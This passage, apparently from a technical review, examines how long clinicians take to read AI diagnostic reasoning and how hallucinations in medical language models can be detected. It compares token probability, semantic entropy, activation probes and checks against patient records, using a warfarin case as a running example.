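The average step-by-step explanation in the radiology experiment was 189 words long. If a doctor reads 200 to 250 words per minute, reading it would take 45 to 57 seconds, compared with 15 to 19 seconds for the short answer. Checking a step against the record would add to these times, and the doctor in the warfarin case would also have to open the medication list.

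*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model spent an average of 519 seconds on each written case. Reading a 189-word explanation would take about a tenth of that time, which seems acceptable for an important decision.

Raw traces are much longer. DeepSeek R1's longer chains were more often wrong, and the review *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that its answers tended to be correct when the chain was under 5,000 characters. That is about 830 words at six characters per word, including the space, or three to four minutes of reading. The average ReasonDiag trace has 156 sentences. At 15 words per sentence, it would take more than nine minutes to read, longer than the physicians in the 2024 trial spent on a whole case. A busy doctor is therefore least likely to finish the traces that most need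 checking.

Doctors may not get to read even short material before a visit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had Google's AMIE system interview 100 patients before urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic. The doctors received the conversation and an automatic summary, but not the model's internal reasoning. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, the doctor reported having no chance to look at either document before the visit. Staff had to email the documents, and the team expects better integration with the clinic's records to help. A display inside the record system would avoid the email, but doctors would still have to fit reading it into the same few minutes.

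### What clinicians think of the displays

Intensive care staff have little time for explanations, and those who use a display there have different jobs. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a display for software that recommends ventilator settings. The software is not a language model, but its users also have to decide quickly whether to trust a recommendation they did not work out themselves.

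In earlier research, the team had shown future users 17 types of explanation and asked which they wanted. The software showed two of these beside its recommendation: how certain it was, and a warning if any of the patient's measurements were highly unusual. Users could open a second level to see the data available to the software, the influence of each measurement and a simplified version of the rules behind the recommendation.

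Four resident physicians and four intensive-care nurses tried a prototype in two group sessions. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians also found the second level useful, but the nurses found it too detailed. Eight people are too few to represent either profession, and the team was looking for design problems and did not measure decisions. Still, the layered design is a sensible way to limit reading time. For the patient on warfarin, the first level could show "warfarin in medication list", with the full reasoning chain one click away.

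In other studies, clinicians graded a model's reasoning. For *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), three clinicians of different seniority labelled 942 reasoning steps from 110 cases as factually wrong, redundant, valid or helpful. Clinicians can evidently examine reasoning closely when that is their task, but a clinician treating a patient has other things to do. The paper mentions the time needed to review the retrieved evidence as a drawback.

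In *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians compared explanations from a small medical model and GPT-5.0. They preferred the small model's explanations for completeness in 92.3% of comparisons that were not ties, but for clarity in only 51.5%. The comparison included only cases that both models diagnosed correctly, so it could not test whether the explanations help physicians catch wrong diagnoses.

In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians compared 12 pairs of reasoning traces and chose the trace in each pair that gave them more confidence in the diagnostic process. In half of the pairs, both traces led to a wrong diagnosis. When the diagnosis is wrong, the trace that inspires more confidence is more dangerous, so a method whose traces physicians prefer may also make its mistakes more convincing.

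The radiology experiment is another reason not to judge a display by users' ratings. The radiologists rated GPT-4's advice about equally helpful in all three formats, but they followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often with the list as with the other two.

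## Detecting hallucinations from the model's own signals

In the radiology experiment, doctors followed about three in ten of GPT-4's fully wrong answers, whether or not they saw its reasoning steps. Interception uses a detector to spot errors instead of relying on the doctor. Some detectors compare the model's statements with outside evidence. Others use only signals from the model: the probabilities of its tokens, the differences between its answers to a repeated question, or the activity inside its network as it writes.

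Researchers judge detectors mainly by three measures. Sensitivity is the share of false statements that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of true statements that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a statement. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false statement scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

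### Token probability

The cheapest signal is one that the model computes anyway. Whenever the software picks a token, it can store the probability that the model gave to that token. If "no" in "no anticoagulants" had a probability of 0.55, the model also gave considerable weight to other continuations, and a detector could flag the phrase. If the probability was 0.98, the phrase would pass. For a sentence of N tokens, a common score is the perplexity:

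perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

This equals 1 if every token was certain and rises as the tokens become less likely. The calculation adds almost no delay.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested this signal on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Nine models each chose a lettered option and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings were nearly always above 80, even for wrong answers, and their AUC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The probability each model gave its chosen letter was a better predictor for every model, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.87.

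Token probability worked best for GPT-4o, where it flagged 87% of wrong answers and 21% of right ones at the threshold the team selected. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold using the same questions. The threshold rounds to 100%, so a probability only slightly below certainty was enough to flag an answer. Token probability was worse at detecting wrong answers from smaller models on the exam used in mainland China, where the AUC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B.

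Clinical advice can be worded in many ways, unlike an exam answer that is a single letter. "No anticoagulants", "not on blood thinners" and "denies anticoagulant use" mean much the same, but the model divides its probability among them. A low probability may therefore reflect the choice of wording rather than doubt about the fact.

Perplexity is a much weaker signal in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored entities (specific items such as names, dates and citations) in answers to medical prompts from the HealthBench test set. Perplexity had an AUC of about 0.65 for both Llama models they tested. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, it found only 20–24% of the hallucinated ones.

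A reasoning chain can also hide a model's uncertainty. The model may assign the biopsy advice a very high probability once the chain contains "no anticoagulants", and any uncertainty would be in that earlier step. This may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues found wrong answers harder to detect after step-by-step prompting.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid the problem of wording by comparing meanings. Their software first asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. Finally, the software calculates how widely the answers spread across the groups:

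SE(x) = −Σ P(Cᵢ | x) · ln P(Cᵢ | x)

Here x is the question, Cᵢ is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(Cᵢ | x) is the probability that an answer falls into that group. The full version calculates it from the token probabilities. The discrete version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, so it needs only the text. It performed about as well as the full version.

Suppose the software asks five times which anticoagulant the patient with back pain takes. Three answers are "none" and two are "warfarin":

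SE = −(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Five answers with five different meanings would give the maximum, ln 5 or about 1.61 nats. If all five answers are "none", there is one group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is 0 and the false statement passes.

More samples help only a little if the model strongly favours the wrong answer. A model that answers "none" 95% of the time will give that answer in all of five samples 77% of the time, and in all of ten samples 60% of the time. With a reasoning model, the software also has to generate a new chain for each sample, because samples that continued from the same chain would all inherit its "no anticoagulants".

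Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They do not claim that the method detects errors a model makes consistently. The false statement about warfarin could be either kind of error, since "no anticoagulants" is such a common phrase that the model may repeat it in every sample.

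Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with one of the sets from the life sciences, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. The researchers had removed the source passages from the question sets because the models made too few mistakes to study with the passages included. The experiment therefore tested what models remembered rather than how they used information in the prompt, such as a patient's medication list.

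Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *From Tokens to Semantics*. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, standard semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.48 for GPT-5.4, no better than chance. Depending on the test set, between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination had all their sampled answers in one group, so their semantic entropy was zero. The researchers work for BNY, a bank, and used general and financial texts, so the figures may differ for clinical texts.

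Some of those answers probably did differ. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which can hide small differences. On a set of financial summaries with easily confused names, standard semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.49 for GPT-5.4. A variant that kept the degree of similarity between answers reached 0.75 on the same answers. In a clinical system, crude grouping could treat "5 mg" and "50 mg" as the same answer.

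Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations when the sampled answers agree. In such cases, token uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven test sets, but between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations had less token uncertainty than the typical correct answer. Pawar and colleagues also trained classifiers to combine token uncertainty with agreement between sampled answers. One family of classifiers gave the best result in nearly half of the comparisons, but no method was best in all of them.

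### What happened with radiology images

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, tested the method on 706 medical images, each with a question. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered every question 15 times. The software then rejected questions whose answers had high entropy, and the team measured accuracy on the rest.

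| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions left after the stricter filter | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |

The paper gives the last figure as 63.8%, but its results for the two sets of images imply 68.3%, which also fits the improvement it reports.

The filter raised overall accuracy, but not on the hardest and most important questions, which asked what was abnormal in an image. GPT-4.1 answered 12.8% of the 125 questions of this type correctly, and only 9.7% of the 31 that the stricter filter kept. The overall improvement came partly from rejecting difficult questions and keeping easier ones, such as what type of scan the image showed.

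GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than GPT-4o, but on 206 images from routine care it was right about as often (34.5% versus 34.0%). The filter let through 126 of GPT-4.1's answers, about 69 of them wrong, and 29 of GPT-4o's, about 15 of them wrong. A hospital that switched to the newer model and kept the same threshold would have let through more than four times as many errors.

Wienholt and colleagues' stricter filter rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3, calculated with base-10 logarithms. It would have missed the uncertain version of the warfarin case, where the three-to-two split between "none" and "warfarin" gives an entropy of 0.29.

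The process took only about 6 seconds per question, compared with 3 for a single answer, because the software ran the samples in parallel. It cost about $0.72 per question, of which $0.61 went on the 210 checks needed to compare 15 answers with each other. Wienholt and colleagues consider the price feasible for daily use, but each of their questions had one short answer. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers per question. A note with 30 claims and one question per claim would need 90 extra answers. Reasoning models add to the delay. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put a single response from one at 5–10 seconds.

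Detecting hallucinations in short answers about images may not require sampling. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works without repeated answers or a second model. It had the highest AUC in 13 of 16 comparisons and averaged 8 points higher than a version of semantic entropy adapted to images.

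### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers accompany false statements. Labelling the examples takes the most work.

Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities and labelled each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. Next, they recorded the hidden state of each token at a layer near the end of the network and trained the probe to predict the labels from it:

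pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i, and w and b are the values the probe learns. The function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error may lie in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

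Once trained, the probe runs while the model writes. The model computes the hidden states anyway, so each score requires only one small multiplication and is available as soon as the token is. Software could flag a false drug name before the sentence is complete.

The medical test used the same HealthBench prompts as above, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B.

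| Detector | AUC | Hallucinated entities found at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.91 | 71% |

The 10% rate corresponds to a specificity of 90%, and the last column is the sensitivity. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, whereas a plain linear probe leaves the model unchanged. LoRA improves detection but can change what the model writes. With a penalty for such changes, the smaller Llama model's output stayed close to the original, and the AUC on general factual answers was still 0.89.

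The probes were far better than the other detectors, but the figures are less reliable because of how the data was labelled. Claude, not doctors, used web searches to decide which medical entities counted as false. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as false. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50.

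The researchers themselves consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. In one experiment, software stopped an answer as soon as a token's score passed a threshold. It could not meaningfully reduce false answers without also losing about half of the correct ones.

The error in the warfarin case also differs from those the probes were trained to find. Obeso and colleagues trained them on invented names, dates and references, and state that the method does not explicitly target text that contradicts a source document. "No anticoagulants" contains no invented entity and is true of most patients. A probe might still detect the error, since the probes also worked on mathematical errors, but the HealthBench result doesn't show that it would. To find such errors, a probe would need training on statements paired with the records they contradict.

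Other medical tests used shorter answers. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on medical exam and research questions for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so they can give a warning before the model writes anything. They predict whether the answer will be wrong but cannot identify which statement is wrong.

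In the same study, changing the activations that the probe had linked to errors did not reliably prevent them. Random sets of 500 neurons, the individual units in the network, predicted errors almost as well as the best selection, so the signal is spread widely. A probe of this kind could trigger a gate to hold an answer, but correcting the answer would require another method.

*MAGIC* (2026) applies a probe to questions about medical images. The probe uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Its AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across two small medical models and three image collections, and was lowest for both models on the radiology questions.

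### Following an error through a reasoning chain

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained two probes that work together while a model reasons. One scores whether each sentence introduces a new error, and the other scores whether the whole chain so far rests on one. In the warfarin case, the sentence score should rise at "no anticoagulants" but may fall at "a needle near the spinal cord is safe", because that follows from the previous step. The chain score should stay high through to the biopsy advice, unless the model corrects the mistake.

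The study used about 8,200 reasoning chains from three open models. Claude 4.5 labelled the sentences, and people checked a sample. The data included general puzzles and questions that require several facts, but no clinical records. To score a sentence, the software averages the hidden states of its tokens, giving later tokens more weight because they reflect more of what the sentence says.

| Model | AUC for single sentences | AUC for the finished chain | Accuracy for the finished chain | Chains with a wrong final answer |
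|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.73 | 78% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 76% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 88% | 48% |

For Llama, the detector's 78% accuracy is only slightly better than it would have got by calling every chain wrong, since about 73% of Llama's chains ended in a wrong answer. The result is much stronger for the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three built for long reasoning.

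Early errors were the hardest to catch, yet they are the ones most worth catching. At a fixed threshold, the sentence probes found only 31–34% of the errors in the first third of Llama's chains, compared with more than 80% in the last third. The probes flagged more sentences near the end, where errors were more common, but they were worse at telling good sentences from bad ones there. Their AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last.

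The chain score also reacts slowly to corrections. In Lu and colleagues' examples, it rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct steps. A gate that relied on the score could stop a model after it had already corrected its advice to account for the warfarin. The study tested only detection, not stopping or correcting a chain.

### Outside the training domain

A hospital would use a probe on different examples from those it was trained on. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on the activity of individual neurons in five small open models, using questions from six domains, including law, finance and science but not medicine. The detectors' average AUC was 0.783 within the training domain and 0.563 in the others.

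This was a severe test, because the type of task changed along with the subject. The finance task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the programming task was to judge whether code had a security flaw. A move from heart disease to spinal infection would be a smaller change. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found a similar drop with answers models wrote from supplied documents, which is closer to clinical use. Both simple probes and more elaborate detectors became nearly random outside their training data.

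The probes of Obeso and colleagues, by contrast, did as well on HealthBench as on the general factual prompts. Their training data covered many subjects, some of them biomedical, and the task was still to find unsupported entities in a long answer. Probes trained on short answers and tested on long ones had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. Changing the task may therefore reduce accuracy more than changing the subject. A hospital that wants to check discharge summaries would need results from discharge summaries, because a good score on exam questions may not carry over.

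Semantic entropy has an advantage here because it requires no labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues found that it outperformed a simple trained classifier on both familiar and new data, and that the classifier deteriorated on the new data. Its threshold still has to suit the model and the task, as the comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 illustrates.

### What a hospital can run on a rented model

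A hospital that rents a closed model cannot see its weights or activations, which rules out some of the detectors.

| Detector | What it needs | Works with a closed model? | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the vendor | Only if the vendor provides them | Almost none |
| Discrete semantic entropy | The text of repeated answers | Yes | Often 10–20 answers, plus comparisons |
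| Probe on the model itself | The model's weights and activations | No | Almost none |
| Probe on a second, open model | The text, and an open model that the hospital runs | Yes | One reading of the text by the second model |

Vendors differ in which token probabilities they provide. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models in 2024 because those models' interfaces gave none. For GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues received the probability of only one candidate token at each step, so they could not see the alternatives.

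A hospital without access to a closed model's activations can still use a probe by passing the model's answer to an open "observer" model and applying the probe to the observer's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes such a system, with observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters that read the source passage, the question and the answer. The probe takes less than half a millisecond, and most of the time is spent running the observer on the text. The probe averages over the whole answer, so it gives one result at the end and does not show which sentence is false.

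Obeso and colleagues also tested probes on text from other models, and the AUC was usually within 0.02–0.04 of the result for the probe's own model. Each probe stayed on the model it was trained with, and that model read the new text. In *CHORD* (2026), three trained detectors dropped almost to chance when moved between models, but that experiment applied a detector trained on one model's activations to the activations of another, where the same numbers can have a different meaning. A hospital could therefore keep its observer and probe when the vendor updates the main model, though it would have to test them again on the new model's answers.

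An observer model's knowledge limits how well it can detect hallucinations. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller observer lacked the knowledge to recognise a correct statement. A hospital that rents one of the strongest models would usually check it with a weaker one. An observer also has no record of whether a patient takes warfarin unless the software supplies the medication list, and a detector could compare the statement with that list directly.

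## Checking statements against the patient record and medical sources

Software can check a model's output against outside evidence. It splits the output into single claims, retrieves the record entries or guideline passages relevant to each one, judges whether they support or contradict the claim, and returns the evidence with the verdict. This is a form of grounding, or tying a statement to a passage that supports it. Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats in every answer, but a check against the record can catch them.

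### The four steps, run on "no anticoagulants"

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares text about a patient with that patient's clinical notes. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the text into statements and checks them against the notes.

VeriFact can split text into sentences or into "atomic claims", statements that each assert one thing. With atomic claims, the two parts of "No anticoagulants, so a biopsy is safe" get separate verdicts. But the splitting can introduce errors. From a summary that listed several tests and their combined findings, the model extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found that models differ widely at this task. Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts from clinical notes,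 while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

VeriFact could judge the statement "no anticoagulants" but not the recommendation "perform an urgent biopsy". Chung and colleagues class instructions as invalid propositions because they are neither true nor false.

The software splits the patient's notes into facts in the same way and stores them. It then searches for facts that resemble the claim in meaning or share words with it, and another model ranks the results. If the claim is "no anticoagulants", a search for matching words alone would miss the fact "takes warfarin". The number of facts retrieved affected VeriFact's accuracy more than any other setting. Accuracy was still improving at 50 facts per claim, the most the team's hardware allowed. Searching the whole record also worked better than searching only the current admission, which could miss a drug that another doctor prescribed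 years ago.

The judge then labels the claim "supported" if the notes fully support it, "not supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it, and "not addressed" if they do not mention it. If the search finds the warfarin, the verdict on "no anticoagulants" should be "not supported", with the entry, its date and a short explanation. In one example from the study, a summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact marked the claim as "not supported".

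A true statement that a patient takes no anticoagulants would be harder to confirm. Few notes state which drugs a patient does not take, so the search would return other facts and the judge might well label the statement "not addressed", as it would an invented one. Fifty similar facts cannot establish that the patient takes no anticoagulants. Software could settle the claim either way by checking every entry in a complete medication list.

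### How closely VeriFact agrees with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on hospital summaries for 100 intensive-care patients. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and one by Llama. Three clinicians independently judged each of 13,290 statements, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. When all three disagreed, other clinicians decided. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that rate, one person would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 statements, so few hospitals could check their summaries by hand.

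| Statements from Llama's summaries | Agreement between two clinicians | Agreement of VeriFact with the final clinician verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The abstract suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task by comparing its 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on atomic claims. VeriFact's figure also measures agreement with the correct verdict, while the clinicians' figure measures agreement with each other. When two clinicians disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can agree less often than each is right. If their errors are independent and each matches the correct verdict 94% of the time, they will agree about 88.5% of the time. On atomic claims, VeriFact's 88.8% would then be worse than a typical clinician's 94%. On sentences, the same calculation puts a clinician at about 92%, roughly level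 with VeriFact.

Most statements in Llama's summaries were true, so overall agreement is weak evidence about the false ones. Any two clinicians agreed only 34% of the time on atomic claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". That is almost exactly what would result if one of the three clinicians objected to each claim and the other two accepted it. VeriFact was also poor at distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed". This matters because a contradiction may need urgent correction, while a statement the record doesn't mention may be new information from the doctor.

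VeriFact did worse on the doctors' own summaries, with about 79% agreement even after the team merged the two negative verdicts. Those doctors had spoken to patients and seen notes that the test data lacked. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop if a doctor edits a model's draft and adds information from the bedside.

The final study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released its data as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, with 13,070 statements and verdicts from additional judge models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek R1. Other researchers can use these to compare judges on the same evidence.

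### CHECK combines a database with a classifier

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, present CHECK, which uses two kinds of evidence. A language model first compares each statement with a database, asking whether the database supports the statement and whether it supports the opposite. With a patient's record as the database, the four possible results would look like this:

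| Supports the statement? | Supports the opposite? | CHECK's label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fact | "Takes warfarin" |
| No | Yes | Hallucination | "No anticoagulants" |
| Yes | Yes | Judgement error | "Takes warfarin", where one note lists the drug and another records that it was stopped |
| No | No | Coverage gap | "No family history of bleeding", where the record does not mention it |

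The database holds summaries of clinical trials, not patients' records. It could help to check a claim about a drug's effects, but not a statement that a patient takes no anticoagulants.

The second kind of evidence comes from a classifier that needs no database. Five language models read the question and the answer, and the software records the probability each model gives to every token. The classifier uses the uncertainty of each model and the differences between them. One measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

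D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P and Q are two models' probabilities for the next token x. Suppose one model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.3, and both give the remaining probability to the same alternative token. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln 3 + 0.1 · ln(1/7) ≈ 0.79. If the two models gave identical probabilities, it would be 0. High values suggest that one model gives a high probability to a token that the others consider unlikely. But three of the five models belong to the Llama family, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

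CHECK accepts a statement if the database and the classifier both indicate that it is true, and flags it if both indicate a hallucination. If they disagree, a person decides. If the database does not cover a statement, the classifier labels it provisionally and a person confirms the label.

### What CHECK's fall from 31% to 0.3% measures

According to the abstract, CHECK reduced the hallucination rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 31% to 0.3%. The team asked the model 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, giving it different amounts of information.

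| What the model received | Factual | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full registry entry | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Curated summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The hallucination rate fell because the model received the curated summary, not because CHECK detected and removed false statements. With only a title, the model had to guess details such as the number of participants. Giving it the full registry entry lowered the rate to 3.6%. The further fall to 0.3% is hard to interpret because the summary was both the model's source and the standard for marking its answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers, so an error in a summary could pass through all three stages unnoticed. People reviewed only a sample of the summaries and verdicts.

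The classifier's results are better evidence about detection. On answers about clinical trials, it had an AUC of 0.95, but at its working threshold it found only 66% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 4% of the factual answers. These results may also be inflated, because the factual examples came mainly from answers based on summaries and the hallucinations from answers based on titles. The classifier could therefore have learned to recognise answers written with little information.

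On descriptions of 60 disorders, the classifier found 97% of the false texts, which GPT-4o had written by altering true text, but wrongly flagged 21% of the true ones. When the team split the texts into atomic claims, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.76 for the disorders and from 0.95 to 0.90 for the trials. A paragraph with several errors gives a classifier more evidence than a single claim does, but a system that has to block individual false sentences must be accurate on single claims.

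The team also tested the classifier on conversations from HealthBench. It was 98.4% accurate at distinguishing GPT-4o's original answers from versions that GPT-4o had deliberately falsified. GPT-4o alone was 96.2% accurate, so these planted errors were easy to recognise. Errors that a model makes unprompted may be less obvious.

On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, the classifier's scores determined which questions got more computing time. GPT-4o answered the 40% of questions with the highest hallucination scores 12 times each, and the majority answer counted. Accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.1%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 1,273. An imperfect detector is acceptable for this use because a false alarm only adds some computation.

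### CuraView and the 45 flagged sentences

*CuraView* is closer to the warfarin case because it checks discharge summaries against the patient's record. It turns the record into a graph that links the patient to diagnoses, drugs and test results. For each sentence in the summary, it retrieves the 20 most relevant items and their direct neighbours in the graph. A language model then gives the sentence one of four grades: explicit support (E1), indirect support (E2), no support (E3) or contradiction (E4). For example, long-term metformin indirectly supports a diagnosis of diabetes. "No anticoagulants" should receive E4, with the warfarin entry as evidence.

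The test used 1,103 sentences from the summaries of 50 patients, into which a language model had inserted errors. After training on similar planted errors from other patients, a 14-billion-parameter model found 90.9% of the contradictions, up from 43.0% before training. Of the sentences the trained model flagged as contradictions, 76.5% were contradictions.

Training on planted errors probably contributed much more to CuraView's advantage than its graph did, although the CuraView team credits much of the advantage to the graph. In the team's own comparison, with Qwen3-Plus as the judge, CuraView had an F1 score (which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct) of 0.658 for contradicted and unsupported statements together. An ordinary text search with the same judge scored 0.639. The trained model scored 0.823.

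CuraView's overall F1 score for contradictions was 0.831, but its scores for individual error types were much lower, with negations at only 0.154 even after training. The most likely explanation is that the model often flagged the right sentence but named the wrong type of error. For example, it might flag "no anticoagulants" as a medication error rather than a negation, which would still be enough to stop the advice.

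The team then ran CuraView on summaries that Meditron-7B, an older medical model, had written for 25 patients. CuraView flagged 45 of the 154 sentences, or 29.2%. No physician checked whether the 45 flagged sentences were false or the other 109 were true, so 29.2% is not a measured hallucination rate.

CuraView classed 38 of the 45 sentences as invented facts, but it may have done so only because the record had a gap or the search failed. In one example from the main test, CuraView flagged a true sentence about intravenous fluids because the record only implied the treatment. Only the other seven sentences belonged to the types that depend on a conflict with the record. The case study shows that CuraView can screen a model's own text, but physicians would need to review the sentences before anyone could calculate an error rate.

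### Finding the stage that went wrong

Developers can know that an answer is false without knowing why the model produced it. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 7,031 questions about medical images and divided the reasoning into three stages: describing the image, recalling the relevant medical knowledge, and combining the two into an answer. For a brain scan, a model might note that fluid appears bright, recall that fluid is bright on a T2-weighted MRI, and conclude that the scan is T2-weighted.

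Because an early mistake can make later stages look wrong, the researchers replaced the earlier stages with reference text before judging the next one. They supplied the reference description of the image to test recall, and both that description and the reference knowledge to test reasoning. The table gives average rates over four question sets for some of the models.

| Model | Correct answers | Visual hallucinations | Knowledge hallucinations | Reasoning hallucinations |
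|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

Visual errors were the most common kind in all 11 models. Most models usually reached a sound conclusion when given the right description and knowledge. Kim and colleagues traced most of the remaining errors in their study to reasoning, but those errors came from text. A check against the written record would do little to catch a misread scan unless the record contained a radiologist's report.

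The visual hallucination rates may be too high. On one question set, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% of the questions correctly, although the judge found hallucinations in 47.8% of its image descriptions. The model therefore answered at least 26% of the questions correctly after giving a description that the judge had marked as false. Some of those errors may have been irrelevant to the question, and some descriptions may have differed from the reference without being wrong. A language model wrote the references, and another kept those that had the right format and supported the correct answer, so a reference with a wrong description could be kept if it still reached the right answer.

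Yang and colleagues also report that training a model on the reference reasoning reduced its hallucinations at the separate stages. Their test needs questions with known answers, so it helps developers choose and improve a model before a hospital uses it but cannot check advice about a new patient.

### Asking the model to check itself

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can correct its own answers about hospital records. The model answers a question about a patient's discharge summaries and then looks for the most significant error in its answer. If it finds one, the software retrieves an earlier mistake from a similar case, along with its correction. The model uses this example to write a new answer, and a final check determines whether the new answer replaces the original.

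The collection of earlier mistakes came from BioMistral-7B, a small medical model that answered 63.8% of 962 questions correctly. Its accuracy was 74.1% for questions with one discharge summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Questions that involve several hospital stays may be harder in themselves, but doctors would most want help with patients who have long histories.

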